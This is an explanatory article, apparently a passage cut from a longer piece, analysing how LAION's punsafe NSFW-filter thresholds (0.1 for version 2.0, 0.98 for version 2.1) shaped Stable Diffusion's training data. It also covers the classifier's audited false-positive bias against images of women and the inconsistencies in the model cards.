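# How training-data filter thresholds shaped Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

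## Stable Diffusion 2, its training images and the unsafe-content score

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from written descriptions. The company Stability AI released the first version in August 2022, building on work by researchers at LMU Munich and the firm Runway, and let anyone download it. Version 2.0 followed in November 2022 and version 2.1 on 7 December. For both, the developers took captioned images from the public web and used an automatic classifier to remove those likely to be sexual. The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, called punsafe, and the developers removed images that scored above a threshold. The threshold was 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for most of the extra training that turned 2.0 into 2.1.

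Many users thought the 0.1 threshold was far too strict. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported accusations of censorship, and the technology news site The Decoder quoted a community moderator who compared the model to a paintbrush, which nobody stops from painting anything. Stability AI concluded that the filter had removed too many harmless pictures of people, and loosened it. Policy writers, by contrast, have supported the filtering. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe version 2 as a "notable empirical success story of data filtering" and argue that developers who skip such filtering foreseeably contribute to abuse.

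These lessons are hard to reconcile. Kamachee and colleagues group 2.0 and 2.1 as one filtered generation, and they date Stability AI's apparent return to sexual training data to SDXL, released in July 2023. But by then the company had already raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, nearly the top of the scale. Perhaps a limit of 0.98 still removes most of the images that matter, in which case the stricter limit sacrificed good pictures of people for little benefit. Or perhaps 2.1 did learn what 2.0 had not, and people stayed away from it for other reasons. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which images each threshold removes and how removing them changes the model.

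### How the model learns from captioned images

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 are latent diffusion models, which combine an autoencoder, a denoising network and a text encoder. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed to generate images.

The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the latent in version 2 is one eighth as wide and as high as the image and has four values at each point, compared with three colour values per pixel in the image. A 512-by-512 image of 786,432 numbers becomes a latent of 16,384. The compression discards fine detail that viewers would hardly notice and keeps the arrangement of the scene.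 Developers train the autoencoder once and do all later training on latents.

The denoising network, a type of neural network called a U-Net, learns by repairing damage. The training program takes the latent $z$ of a real image, picks a random step $t$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at early steps, when the image is nearly intact, and close to 0 at late ones, when almost nothing but noise remains. The U-Net receives the mixture, the step and the caption $y$, and has to estimate the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink the average squared error:

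$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise and $\tau(y)$ is the caption in numerical form. The 768-pixel models predict a fixed blend of noise and image instead, but the same principle applies. To estimate the noise well, the network must have learned something about the kind of image underneath. For example, a network trained on many pictures of dogs can use the caption "a dog on a beach" to identify which part of a grey smear is probably the dog.

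The text encoder supplies $\tau(y)$. Version 2 uses OpenCLIP-ViT/H, an open counterpart of OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with texts. The encoder's output enters the U-Net through cross-attention, which weights the information from each piece of the caption by its relevance to each location in the latent. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the U-Net to remove the noise a little at a time, guided by the user's text, and passes the result to the decoder.

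Stability AI used a pretrained text encoder and kept it fixed, so the punsafe threshold affected the U-Net but not the encoder. A user of 2.0 could type a word that the encoder represents well and still get a poor picture, because the U-Net had seen few matching images. Version 2 also introduced a new encoder, which complicates comparisons with version 1, but 2.0 and 2.1 use the same one. Meyer reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the loss of sexual content to the cleaned training data, but attributed users' trouble with celebrities and artists' styles to the way the new version encodes data.

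### Why rare subjects come out badly

Training minimises the average error over all the images, so a subject that appears in few of them contributes little to that average, and the network gets few corrections on it. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) contrasts a generic bird, which image models usually draw well, with a Mountain Bluebird, which they tend to blur or get wrong. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares four image models with natural photographs and finds the larger mismatches among concepts that are rare in the photographs.

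Rare subjects might also be harder to generate, so it helps to vary how often a subject appears while keeping the subject the same. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) did this in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, using pictures of one coloured shape partly hidden behind another. They made 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations of shape and colour, and trained small diffusion models on them. With that balanced set, a plain text prompt produced the right picture more than 90% of the time. They then replaced some of the images of a given concept, such as a red shape at the back, with other combinations. Accuracy fell gradually until the concept was in about 1% of the training images, and collapsed below that. The pattern was similar for photographs of celebrities with and without hats.

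The 1% figure applies to that small set, where it equals 540 images. In a collection of two billion, 1% would be twenty million images, and Stable Diffusion can draw many subjects far rarer than that. The shape of the curve may still carry over, in which case a filter could remove many images of a subject with little visible effect, but removing slightly more would ruin the model's ability to draw it.

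In another test, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed every training picture with a square in front but kept squares at the back. Prompts for a square in front then failed completely. But when they used example pictures of what they wanted to adjust the encoded prompt directly, the model drew the right combination more than half the time. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, especially when related images stayed in the training set.

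Images that a filter removes by mistake have the same effects as those it removes correctly. If a classifier mistakes ordinary photographs of people for sexual ones, a strict threshold also makes ordinary people rarer in the training data. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) gave this explanation for the trouble users had generating people with 2.0.

### LAION-5B and the punsafe score

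The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index built by the German non-profit LAION. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they made the index. They took images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used the alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the picture, as the caption. They then used CLIP to measure how well each caption matched its image and discarded the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. This left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. The index holds links and captions but no images, so anyone who wants to train on it must download the pictures from their original addresses.

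LAION left most of the sexual material in and labelled it. Each entry carries a score from the organisation's own NSFW classifier ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual or pornographic), and Schuhmann and colleagues reported that the classifier had flagged 3% of the images, or roughly 175 million. They wanted researchers to be able to study such data and recommended the dataset for academic research only. They left each user to decide what to exclude, which for a commercial model meant the company training it. LAION's release announcement called the dataset uncurated and warned that harmful images might remain even in a subset filtered for safety.

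(The index has since changed. In August 2024 LAION (2024) published a successor, Re-LAION-5B, without the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* put the number of deleted links at more than 2,000. Stability AI trained 2.0 and 2.1 on the earlier index.)

Punsafe is the classifier's estimate of how likely an image is to be sexual. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, documentation for a current tool built on the same detector, gives the scale as 0 for safe and 1 for NSFW. A higher score means that NSFW content is more likely, not that it is more explicit. The score does not cover violence or other disturbing content, for which LAION used a separate classifier called Q16.

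The filtering rule is to keep an image if its score is below the threshold. A low threshold is strict and a high one is loose. The notation invites the opposite reading, because the release documents write the setting as "punsafe=0.98", which looks like a description of the images that went in. Stability AI's own words settle the direction: the company labelled 0.1 "conservative" in the model card, and in the announcement of 2.1 Stability AI described the new filter as less aggressive. Three invented images show the effect:

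| Invented image | punsafe | Threshold 0.1 (version 2.0) | Threshold 0.98 (version 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lake in the mountains | 0.03 | Keep | Keep |
| A swimmer on a beach | 0.40 | Drop | Keep |
| An explicit photograph | 0.99 | Drop | Drop |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 changes the outcome only for the picture of the swimmer. Every image that passes at 0.1 also passes at 0.98, and the looser setting adds images that score between the two. The thresholds are cutoffs on the classifier's score, not shares of the images, so a threshold of 0.98 does not let in 98% of the sexual pictures. The training set may not grow much either, because the increase depends on how many images score between 0.1 and 0.98. If nearly all explicit photographs score above 0.98, the looser filter still removes them, but if many score 0.9, it lets those in along with the swimmers.

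### Where developers can control content, and what a download leaves in place

The earliest way a developer can limit what an image model produces is to filter its training data. After training, the developer can instead edit the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, which researchers call concept erasure or unlearning. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and add an output safety checker, a separate classifier that blocks finished images it classifies as unsafe.

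A company that keeps its model on its own servers can combine several safeguards. When OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, screened users' prompts, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Stability AI released open weights, so anyone could download the model's parameters, run them on their own machine and modify them. The output checker is a separate program, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Version 1 came with a checker that users could easily switch off. One user in the fast.ai forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2* had the impression that it was off from the start in 2.0, but this is not an official account.

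Data filtering and concept erasure both affect a model's weights, so every downloaded copy keeps their effects. There are many copies. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* accompanies a version of 2.1 that Hugging Face converted for Apple computers, and Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* is the company's catalogue entry for the 768-pixel version. Users have since found the official version 2 pages on Hugging Face gone, but a developer cannot recall copies that others have already saved.

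This helps to explain why Stability AI filtered the data. A diffusion model can combine things it learned from separate pictures. According to Meyer, Mostaque told users that the company could not let the model generate both children and pornography, because that would be disastrous. A checker that users can remove would not have prevented the model from combining them.

The effect of filtering the training data remains in the model people download, but it may not last if they fine-tune that model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Stability AI made version 2.1 this way, by continuing to train 2.0's finished weights with the looser filter. Anyone with the weights, suitable images and enough computing power can do the same with images they choose. For a narrow purpose, such as teaching a model to draw one particular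 pet, a handful of pictures may be enough.

The Decoder reported that Mostaque answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that users could fine-tune the model on NSFW content themselves. Kamachee and colleagues use the same fact to argue for filtering. They write that most concept erasure is brittle, and that clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can partly undo it. Someone who wants sexual images from a model that never learned them must first train it to make them, and Kamachee and colleagues consider that work a substantial barrier. The size of the barrier depends on how much data, computing time and skill the training takes, and on whether somebody else has already done it and shared the result.

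## What the release documents say about versions 2.0 and 2.1

The fine-tuning that turned 2.0 into 2.1 was short compared with the training before it. Stability AI published the training schedules in its model cards, the documentation that accompanies a model's files. Each version came in two sizes, for images 512 and 768 pixels wide. The table combines Stability AI's card for 2.0 with the card for 2.1, which Hugging Face reproduced alongside its converted copy of the model.

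| Model | Starting point | Training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | From scratch | 550,000 steps at 256 pixels, then 850,000 at 512 | 0.1 |
| 2.0, 768 pixels | 2.0, 512 pixels | 150,000 steps, then 140,000 on a 768-pixel subset | 0.1 |
| 2.1, 512 pixels | 2.0, 512 pixels | 220,000 steps | 0.98 |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 2.0, 768 pixels | 55,000 steps, then 155,000 | 0.1, then 0.98 |

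Each step updates the weights once, after a batch of 2,048 images, according to the cards. The 512-pixel version of 2.0 was trained on about 2.9 billion images, counting repeats, and the move to 2.1 added another 450 million with the looser filter. Steps at the 0.98 threshold make up about 14% of all training steps for the 512-pixel 2.1 and about 8% for the 768-pixel model.

Most of the images in those late steps would probably have passed the strict filter. The cards do not give the share of newly admitted images, those that score between 0.1 and 0.98. If they made up 1% of the new training set, the 768-pixel model was trained on about 3 million of them, counting repeats. If they made up 10%, the figure is about 32 million. Late training can still change a model a good deal, which is why fine-tuning works, but 2.1 is very different from a model trained at 0.98 throughout.

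The NSFW filter was one of two. Images for 2.0 also needed an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 from a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits this selection to DeepFloyd, a team within the company, which chose the images before the NSFW filter was applied. The 2.0 release also included specialised models, such as one for inpainting (redrawing part of an existing picture). The card for 2.1 lists no new inpainting model, so users of that tool stayed with the one trained at the 0.1 NSFW threshold.

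### Complaints about 2.0 and their causes

The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) reported that users were angry on the day of the release. One wrote that the company had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for weakening something. Users missed being able to generate nudity, photorealistic celebrities and imitations of particular artists. Many used to add the name of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, to their prompts to get a polished picture, but this no longer worked. But one user found 2.0 better at interpreting prompts and making coherent photographic images, and some pointed out that version 1 still worked and that anyone could train nudity back into the new model.

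Mostaque attributed only the loss of nudity to the filter, and attributed the other losses to the new text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

This is a plausible mechanism. If an artist's name appeared in many of the captions used to train the encoder, the encoder can represent it distinctively, and the U-Net can learn to associate that representation with a style. If the name was rare in those captions, the encoder's output indicates little more than an unspecified artist. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also attributed the failure of Rutkowski's name to the encoder, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*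 called the encoder the single most relevant change in the release. But Mostaque noted that the data behind OpenAI's CLIP was unknown, so he was presumably inferring its contents from how the model behaved. Because Stability AI replaced both the encoder and the training images in the same release, either change could have caused a prompt that worked in version 1 to fail in 2.0.

Many users suspected that the company had deleted artists' work to avoid lawsuits. Mostaque told The Verge that there had been "no specific filtering of artists". He did not answer its question about legal motives.

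Version 2.1 offers a rough check on the encoder explanation because it uses the same fixed encoder as 2.0, so any improvement must have another cause. Stability AI announced that 2.1 brought back many of the old prompts, was much better than 2.0 at various art styles, and produced "fantastic images of people and pop culture". If that is right, the encoder was not the whole problem. A filter that discards many photographs of people will probably discard some of celebrities. Art styles may have improved because of the extra training, or because the strict filter had removed paintings as well as photographs. The announcement is promotional and contains no measurements, so I would not rely on it heavily.

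On this evidence, the filter caused the loss of nudity, the encoder was the main cause of the loss of artists' names, and both probably contributed to the loss of celebrities.

The Verge, The Decoder and Meyer all covered the backlash in November, but none of them lists version 2.0's trouble depicting ordinary people among the complaints. Two weeks later, in its own account, Stability AI gave this as the main reason for changing the filter.

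### Why Stability AI loosened the filter

Mostaque at first defended the strict filter as a sensible starting point. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he argued that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier, and he compared the model to a pizza base on which users could put their own toppings. In version 2.1, the company itself restored some of the material it had filtered out.

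Stability AI said it loosened the filter for version 2.1 because the training images had too few people. It wrote that the earlier filter had "dramatically cut down" their number, but that the same dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. Removing pictures of people raises the share of everything else, which could explain the improvement, although the aesthetic selection may also have favoured attractive buildings and views. The company said the looser setting produced fewer false positives, which are harmless images that the classifier marks as unsafe.

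The punsafe scale makes this explanation plausible. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 removes every image that scores 0.2, though about 80% of them are harmless. Under the same assumption, a threshold of 0.98 keeps every image that scores 0.9, and about 90% of those are sexual. Stability AI maintained that the new filter "still stripped out adult content". That could be true if few images score near 0.9, or if the classifier gives harmless images scores that are far too high.

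Stability AI published no counts that would settle the question, and it did not explain why it raised the threshold as far as 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 would also have readmitted many harmless images, while still excluding every image the classifier rated more likely sexual than not.

### Errors and gaps in the model cards

The model card for 2.1 gives two different filter thresholds. The introduction and the list of training runs give 0.98, but the paragraph headed "Training Data" says the images were filtered at 0.1, with the word "conservative" in brackets. The same paragraph appears in the card for 2.0, so someone most likely copied it and forgot to update it. The 0.98 figure is more credible because it comes with exact step counts and agrees with the announcement of a less restrictive filter. The 0.1 figure is at least partly right for the 768-pixel model, since the first 55,000 additional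 steps used it.

A proposed edit on Hugging Face would have deleted the outdated paragraph and left an empty heading. Later copies of the card still contain the paragraph. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the 768-pixel 2.1 has the same conflict and a second one, because its summary describes the fine-tuning at 0.98 but its list of training runs ends with those of 2.0. A company that checked only the training details before adopting 2.1 would conclude that it was getting the strictly filtered model.

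The card and the announcement also give different accounts of the training images. According to the card, Stability AI trained 2.1 on the "same dataset" as 2.0. In the announcement, the company listed the differences as "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering". Most likely, both versions drew on the same aesthetic selection from LAION-5B, and the looser filter let more of it through. But the company listed more data and looser filtering separately, so it may also have added images from elsewhere, in which case the threshold was not the only change to the data.

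Other entries in the model cards are no more reliable. The carbon emissions section is still headed "Stable Diffusion v1" and lists 200,000 hours of computing for both 2.0 and 2.1, even though 2.1 needed additional training. Both cards also warn that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly", and don't mention the improvement that was the main purpose of 2.1.

The cards compare the general quality of the models' pictures using 10,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Stability AI reported no separate results for people or nudity, which the threshold was most likely to affect. It also didn't report how many images each threshold removed or what those images showed. The cards refer readers to the LAION-5B paper and its reviewers' comments for details of the filter, but these can't explain a threshold that Stability AI chose for its own model.

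### What a comparison of the versions can show

Comparing version 1 with 2.0 reveals little about the filter, because Stability AI changed so much else. It replaced the text encoder and trained the new U-Net from scratch instead of continuing from the old weights. It also applied an aesthetic cut-off of 4.5 from the start, whereas version 1 had used several subsets of LAION-5B, one of them with a cut-off of 5. If 2.0 draws fewer nudes than version 1, the filter is an obvious possible cause, but any of these other changes could have contributed.

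Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share an architecture and a text encoder, and 2.1 starts from the finished weights of 2.0. They differ only in the filter threshold, the extra training and the "more data", though it is unclear what that phrase meant.

Because 2.1 also received extra training, comparing it with 2.0 is not a controlled experiment. A control would be the 2.0 weights trained for the same number of additional steps at 0.1, but the cards list no such model. The 768-pixel version came close to providing one, because its additional training began with 55,000 steps at 0.1. If Stability AI had released the weights from the end of those steps, researchers could have compared the model before and after the filter changed, though they would still have had to allow for the 155,000 steps that followed.

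More training on the same strictly filtered pictures could well improve hands and faces, so better anatomy in 2.1 is only weak evidence that the old filter was the problem. Extra training is much less likely to teach a model to draw explicit scenes, provided that the classifier had kept most such scenes out of the data. If 2.1 produces clearly more explicit images than 2.0, the looser filter is therefore the best explanation.

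A finding that 2.1 produces few explicit images would be harder to interpret. A threshold of 0.98 may remove most of the pornography, or it may let plenty through and 155,000 steps were too few for the model to learn from it. A developer who trained a new model from scratch at 0.98 might therefore not get the same result.

Users' impressions are also weak evidence because people were learning to write better prompts between the two releases. Negative prompts, which describe what a picture should not contain, worked "incredibly well" in 2.0, according to Willison. Stability AI wrote that they worked even better in 2.1, and its announcement includes a portrait made with a long list of them, covering blur, deformity and badly drawn hands. A user who was disappointed with 2.0 in November and pleased with 2.1 in December may have had a better model, a better prompt, or both.

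### Where the weights are now

Stability AI no longer offers the version 2 weights on its public Hugging Face pages. Its page for 2.1, *stable-diffusion-2-1*, was still online in late September 2025, with 36.3 gigabytes of files. By mid-December the 512-pixel model of 2.0 had disappeared. xzhang14 reported in *Repository Not Found for url* that an online course exercise failed because it could not download that model, and the code in the error message appears to contain a timestamp of 15 December 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company deleted the files or made them private.

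Stability AI's reason for withdrawing both versions is uncertain. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, by lzwjava, contains an AI-generated answer according to which the company wanted to simplify its range and prepare for the European Union's AI Act. According to the same answer, the GitHub code repository is also gone. Chatbots sometimes invent such explanations, so the company would need to confirm the motive.

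Copies are easy to find. In July 2026, a third party's copy of the 512-pixel 2.1 was available on Hugging Face. It included the card with its two conflicting thresholds, and had been downloaded 156 times in the previous month. Another copy, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion 2 1 base*, was online in September. Microsoft's catalogue still lists the 768-pixel model as generally available. According to a copy of the project's notes on GitLink, Stability AI used the 768-pixel model to build Stable unCLIP 2.1, which makes variations of existing images and was released in March 2023.

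Some people want the old model back for its looks. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user praised its colours and less polished style and asked for a "clean, unfiltered version" close to the original release, although Stability AI had filtered the original. A volunteer responded by setting up a version that runs online. Researchers who want to compare 2.0 with 2.1 now also depend on unofficial copies. They have to trust that the uploaders changed nothing, or check the files against a checksum that someone recorded before the official pages disappeared.

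## Audits of the classifier and of the images it scored

The classifier that produces the punsafe score is still easier to find than the models whose training data it filtered. LAION published its code and weights, and as of 2026 NVIDIA still includes the classifier in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data. Some researchers have tested the classifier on photographs of people, and others have searched LAION-5B for material that the classifier failed to flag or that nobody had acted on. None of them had Stability AI's own training set, so what the two thresholds removed from it has to be inferred.

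### How LAION built the classifier

CLIP's image encoder first converts a picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that pictures of similar things get similar lists. A small neural network then turns the embedding into a single score. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, which documents the code, the network passes the 768 numbers through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to one output. That makes about 214,000 weights, against 428 million in the CLIP model. The last step squeezes the output $a$ into the range from 0 to 1:

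$$\text{punsafe} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

An output of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The strict threshold of 0.1 corresponds to an output of about −2.2, and the loose threshold of 0.98 to about 3.9. The curve is nearly flat beyond those values, so scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

To find safe and unsafe pictures for training the network, Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION chose keywords for five categories and searched LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller index, for images whose embeddings were close to those of the keywords. They added artworks and anime pictures from two other collections. This gave them about 682,000 images: 369,507 "neutral", 207,969 "porn", 39,026 "drawing", 37,914 "sexy" and 28,134 "hentai" (sexual drawings in the style of Japanese comics). They counted neutral pictures and drawings as safe and the other three categories as unsafe.

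This method used CLIP's own associations as the labels. If CLIP placed a harmless photograph near a sexual keyword, the photograph entered the training set as an example of unsafe content, and the paper mentions hand-checking only for the test images. LAION's labels also include a "sexy" category, so a swimwear photograph without nudity may be a correct detection by those labels but a false positive by almost anyone else's.

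The final classifier may not have been trained on exactly these images. Schuhmann and colleagues first trained an EfficientNetV2 that took images directly as input, then switched to a CLIP-based classifier, and they describe the 682,000 images in the passage about that switch. According to a later audit, the final classifier was trained on about 242,000 images.

LAION tested the final version on 3,000 hand-labelled images, half of them unsafe. In its release announcement, it reported an accuracy of 0.961, or about 117 mistakes. Accuracy does not separate explicit images that the classifier missed from harmless ones that it flagged, and the two errors have very different consequences for a training filter.

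### Missed images and false positives

A stricter filter misses fewer explicit images but discards more harmless ones. The number of harmless images lost for each additional explicit image caught depends on how common explicit images are in the data.

Schuhmann and colleagues published separate error rates only for the earlier EfficientNetV2 classifier. It caught 96.45% of unsafe images and wrongly discarded 7.96% of safe ones. Suppose a developer applies a filter with those rates to a million images, of which 3% are explicit:

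| | Explicit | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 28,935 | 77,212 | 106,147 |
| Kept | 1,065 | 892,788 | 893,853 |

Almost three-quarters of the removed images are harmless, although the classifier correctly labels more than 90% of both safe and explicit images. Safe images outnumber explicit ones by 32 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them causes many harmless images to be removed. The classifier also misses some explicit images, and at the same rates, about 2.1 million would remain in a collection of two billion.

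The final classifier discards far fewer harmless images than this, at least at a threshold of 0.5, where it flagged 2.9% of LAION-5B's images with English captions and 3.3% of those with captions in other languages. Even if every flagged image were harmless, the false positive rate could not be much above 3%. The older classifier's test may have been harder, since drawings made up half of its safe images and are surely a much smaller part of the web.

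The same imbalance affects what a score means. In the 682,000 training images, 40% counted as unsafe, while the true share in LAION-5B may be around 3%. A network that learns from the first mixture will tend to give scores that are too high for the second. If the scores were accurate for the training mixture, and if explicit and harmless pictures on the web resemble those in training, the correction for a score $s$ is

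$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.40/0.60}$$

where $p$ is the corrected probability that the image is sexual. A score of 0.1 then means about 0.5%, a score of 0.9 about 29%, and a score of 0.98 about 69%.

I would not rely on the exact figures, because the final classifier's training mixture is uncertain and neural networks are often overconfident. But the direction of the error is fairly clear, and it makes Stability AI's decision to raise the threshold to 0.98 easier to understand. On the corrected figures, most images that scored 0.9 are harmless, so readmitting them to recover harmless images is easier to defend than it would be if that score meant a 90% chance of sexual content. The other 29% are sexual images that were left out of 2.0's training data.

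### How many images the two thresholds remove

When LAION prepared its cleaned index in 2024, it found that a threshold of 0.45 removed 3.044% of the images, about 176 million. Nearly the same share scores above 0.5, so very few images score between 0.45 and 0.5. LAION's published statistics do not include the share of images that score above 0.1 or above 0.98.

For one version of the cleaned index, LAION removed images that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their captions. These made up 1.121% of the total, so at least that share of images scored above 0.95. Since 3.044% scored above 0.45, at most about 1.9% of the index scored between 0.45 and 0.95.

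The 0.98 threshold therefore removes at most about 3% of LAION-5B, and the 0.1 threshold removes at least that much. The number of images scoring between 0.1 and 0.45 is unknown. Most of them are probably harmless, and they may well be the bulk of what Stability AI readmitted for 2.1. The company also selected images for their looks before it applied the NSFW filter, which could have raised or lowered the share removed at each threshold. The original index included the scores, so anyone who still has it could count the images at each threshold.

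### False positives among pictures of people

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested LAION's classifier at a threshold of 0.7. They used images they assumed were safe and counted every flagged image as a false positive.

They used two collections of photographs in which annotators had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown. One was 11,106 images from Google Conceptual Captions, gathered automatically from the web. The other was 11,628 images from COCO, which shows everyday scenes. They kept only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same group, for example all women. As a control, they used 11,685 images from PASS, a dataset without people.

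On the control images the classifier made a single mistake, a rate of 0.009%. On pictures of people it made many more:

| People shown | False positives, Conceptual Captions | False positives, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Women | 18.5% | 5.1% |
| Men | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Lighter skin | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Darker skin | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Children (0–14) | 1.2% | no age data |
| Young people (15–29) | 12.3% | no age data |
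| Adults (30–64) | 3.5% | no age data |
| Seniors (65 and over) | 0% | no age data |

The gap between women and men in the first collection is 17.9 percentage points. Women appear in just over a third of those pictures but in about nine-tenths of the ones the classifier wrongly flagged. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The classifier flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

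Leu and colleagues covered random regions of pictures and recorded how the score changed, to find out which parts raised it. The face contributed most in nearly every flagged picture, and exposed skin seemed to have a smaller effect. In one picture, a woman's face contributed more than the much barer body of the man next to her.

Some of the 18.5% may be a matter of definition, because LAION's training labels count "sexy" pictures as unsafe and Conceptual Captions draws on the open web, where photographs of women include a good deal of swimwear and fashion. Leu and colleagues suggest that this collection may contain more images that resemble NSFW material, and they mention some with a more sexual tone. COCO is a better test of everyday photographs. The error rate there is much lower, but the classifier still flags pictures of women more than six times as often as pictures of men, so the difference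 between the collections can't explain the whole gap.

LAION's totals also suggest that the higher rate doesn't apply to the whole index. If a third of the images in LAION-5B showed people and 7.5% of those were false positives, these false positives would make up 2.5% of the index. Only 3% of the index scores above 0.5, so pornography could account for only about 0.5%. Either fewer than a third of LAION-5B's images show people, or its pictures of people are less likely to trigger the classifier than those in Conceptual Captions.

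The results for skin tone and age are less certain. Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by about eight to one in both collections, and the 1.9% rate for darker skin represents only about 20 pictures. The study doesn't break down skin tone by gender, so an uneven mix of women and men could explain part of the difference. The 1.2% rate for children represents nine pictures out of 745. The paper's discussion attributes the highest error rate among children to LAION's classifier, but in the paper's table the highest rate is 9.1%, for the output safety checker from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

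That checker flagged 5.5% of the women and 4.1% of the men in Conceptual Captions. A third classifier, which works on the pixels without CLIP, flagged 1.2% of the women and 0.2% of the men. LAION's classifier therefore had the highest false positive rate of the three on pictures of people and the lowest on pictures without them. A classifier with a low false positive rate can still miss most pornography, but Leu and colleagues didn't measure misses because they had no reliable set of explicit images and had ethical objections to downloading one.

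### What a threshold of 0.1 does to pictures of people

The audit used a threshold of 0.7, between Stability AI's two settings. The strict filter used a lower threshold, 0.1, so it would have removed at least 18.5% of the women in Conceptual Captions and 5.1% of those in COCO. The loose filter would have removed at most those shares.

The average scores that Leu and colleagues report make it possible to set an upper limit as well. Let $m$ be the average score of a collection, and let $f_{0.7}$ and $f_{0.1}$ be the shares of its images that score above 0.7 and 0.1. Images in the first group contribute at least 0.7 each to the average, and those between the two thresholds at least 0.1 each. Therefore

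$$f_{0.1} \le f_{0.7} + \frac{m - 0.7\,f_{0.7}}{0.1}$$

Allowing for rounding in the averages, this gives:

| Collection | Average score | Share above 0.7 | Possible share above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, no people | 0.001 | 0.009% | 0.009% to 1.5% |
| COCO, people | 0.045 | 2.1% | 2.1% to 33% |
| Conceptual Captions, people | 0.106 | 7.5% | 7.5% to 61% |

These ranges are wide, but they establish that the strict filter removes a larger share of pictures of people than of pictures without them. That fits Stability AI's account, in which 2.0 had too few pictures of people to learn from and did well on buildings and landscapes. The size of the difference is unclear. The highest figures are correct only if every image between the thresholds scored barely above 0.1, which is unlikely. If the flagged pictures in Conceptual Captions scored 0.9 on average, more than half of the pictures of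 people would have passed even at 0.1. The audit doesn't confirm Stability AI's claim that the filter removed a large share of the people, though the claim may be right.

The filter also removes a larger proportion of women's pictures than men's. Among the Conceptual Captions pictures that Leu and colleagues sorted by gender, women make up 36% before filtering and 32% after filtering at 0.7. A threshold of 0.1 would probably lower the share further, because the average score of the men's pictures is likely to be very low. Developers have measured this kind of imbalance in a finished image model, where it affects which people the model draws.

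Version 2.0 may therefore have lost more of its ability to draw young women than to draw older men. Users who complained about badly drawn people didn't distinguish between these groups, but a fair test would have to evaluate them separately.

### Content the score does not measure

Punsafe is computed from the image alone, but a model like Stable Diffusion learns from the caption too. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined the captions of 12.8 million entries from the English part of LAION-5B. It used a language classifier that estimates whether a text is hateful, whether it targets a particular person or group, and whether it is aggressive.

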